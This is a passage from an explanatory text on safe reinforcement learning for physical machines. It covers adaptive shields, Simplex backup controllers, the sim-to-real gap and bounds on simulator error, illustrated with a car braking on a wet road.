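The guarantee is probabilistic, since the measurements contain noise, and it depends on the experts' assumptions. In this example, $\theta$ and $\varphi$ never change, so the shield only tightens its bounds. If the rails become slippery halfway through the journey, the shield still relies on bounds that were right for dry rails. In a second example, the slope of the track can vary from place to place, but the experts must state how quickly.

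*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that adapts to changes in properties such as friction, mass and gravity. Neural networks first learn a set of typical motions from earlier data. During operation, the shield finds the mix of these motions that best fits recent observations and uses it to predict the result of each candidate action. It adds a safety margin based on recent prediction errors, and aims for the error to exceed this margin only 2% of the time. If no candidate passes the safety check, the shield picks the one with the best safety score.

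In simulated tasks with wheeled robots, Kwon and colleagues' method had fewer violations than standard constrained methods while earning competitive rewards. It also worked well when physical properties were outside the training range. But its shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, which is not far enough for a car that needs 25 metres to stop. Even if a safe action is available at every step, the theorem allows violations in 2% of steps, or 20 in an episode of 1,000. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" if the earlier data cover extreme conditions poorly. They haven't yet tested the method on a physical robot.

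### Backup controllers

The *Simplex architecture*, a design for control software from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still keep the system safe from its current state. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the simple one. The complex controller can be a learning agent, since the safety argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Several methods described earlier follow this pattern, including SOOPER with its safe baseline policy.

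Simplex protects against errors in the learner, but its two controllers usually share the same sensors, motors and assumptions. In the car example, the trusted backup controller applies full braking. The switch hands control to it 25 metres from the wall, a distance based on a deceleration of 8 m/s². The car can't slow that quickly on the wet road, so it hits the wall even with the backup controller in charge.

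A backup is more useful if it fails for different reasons from the main system. An overflow pipe near the top of the water tank works even if the gauge sticks, the pressure rises and the shield's software crashes. It doesn't prevent the tank from running dry. It also relies on the assumption that the pipe is wide enough for the strongest inflow, but this is much easier to check than a model of the whole system.

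### Simulators as prior knowledge

A simulator is also a model, and most robot policies trained by reinforcement learning probably depend on one. Vignola and colleagues explain that learning on real machines takes too many trials and is too dangerous, which largely limits reinforcement learning to tasks that engineers can simulate accurately or demonstrate well. Engineers then usually freeze the policy before installing it. A frozen policy doesn't explore, and its test results remain valid because it isn't updated. Each update would produce a new policy that nobody has tested.

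The difference between simulator and machine is called the *sim-to-real gap* in reinforcement learning and *model-plant mismatch* in control theory, as *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) notes. It can affect safety more than it affects average performance. A policy trained to reach the wall quickly learns to brake at the last moment that works in the simulator. If the simulated brakes decelerate at 8 m/s², the policy leaves no margin for weaker braking, such as on a wet road. Once frozen, the policy can't learn from the resulting accident and will repeat it the next time the road is wet.

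A common remedy is to vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. This makes the policy less sensitive to errors in any single setting, but somebody has to choose the range, and effects missing from the simulator can't be varied.

Wendl and colleagues turn the gap into an explicit assumption. Their set of possible models contains every function $f$ with

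$$|f(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)| \le u(s,a),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the simulator's prediction and $u$ is a bound on its error. The baseline policy must meet the cost budget in all of these models. If the simulator gives the car 8 m/s² of braking and the engineers allow for an error of 1, a baseline designed for 7 m/s² starts to brake at 28.6 metres. On the wet road, it still hits the wall at 13 m/s. Engineers can estimate $u$ by comparing the simulator with records from the machine, but records from dry days don't contain the error that matters here.

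Learning on the real machine can correct some of the simulator's errors. On the small race car, for example, SOOPER improved on a baseline from a simple simulator. A mistake there does little damage because the car drives among tyres, but a machine that can injure people needs a reliable bound on the simulator's error before its first real episode.

Continued learning also corrects only the errors that show up in the data. A car that always keeps 50 metres from obstacles and brakes gently may drive for years without collecting data on how well its tyres grip a wet road. To measure this safely, it needs to brake hard occasionally with plenty of empty road ahead.
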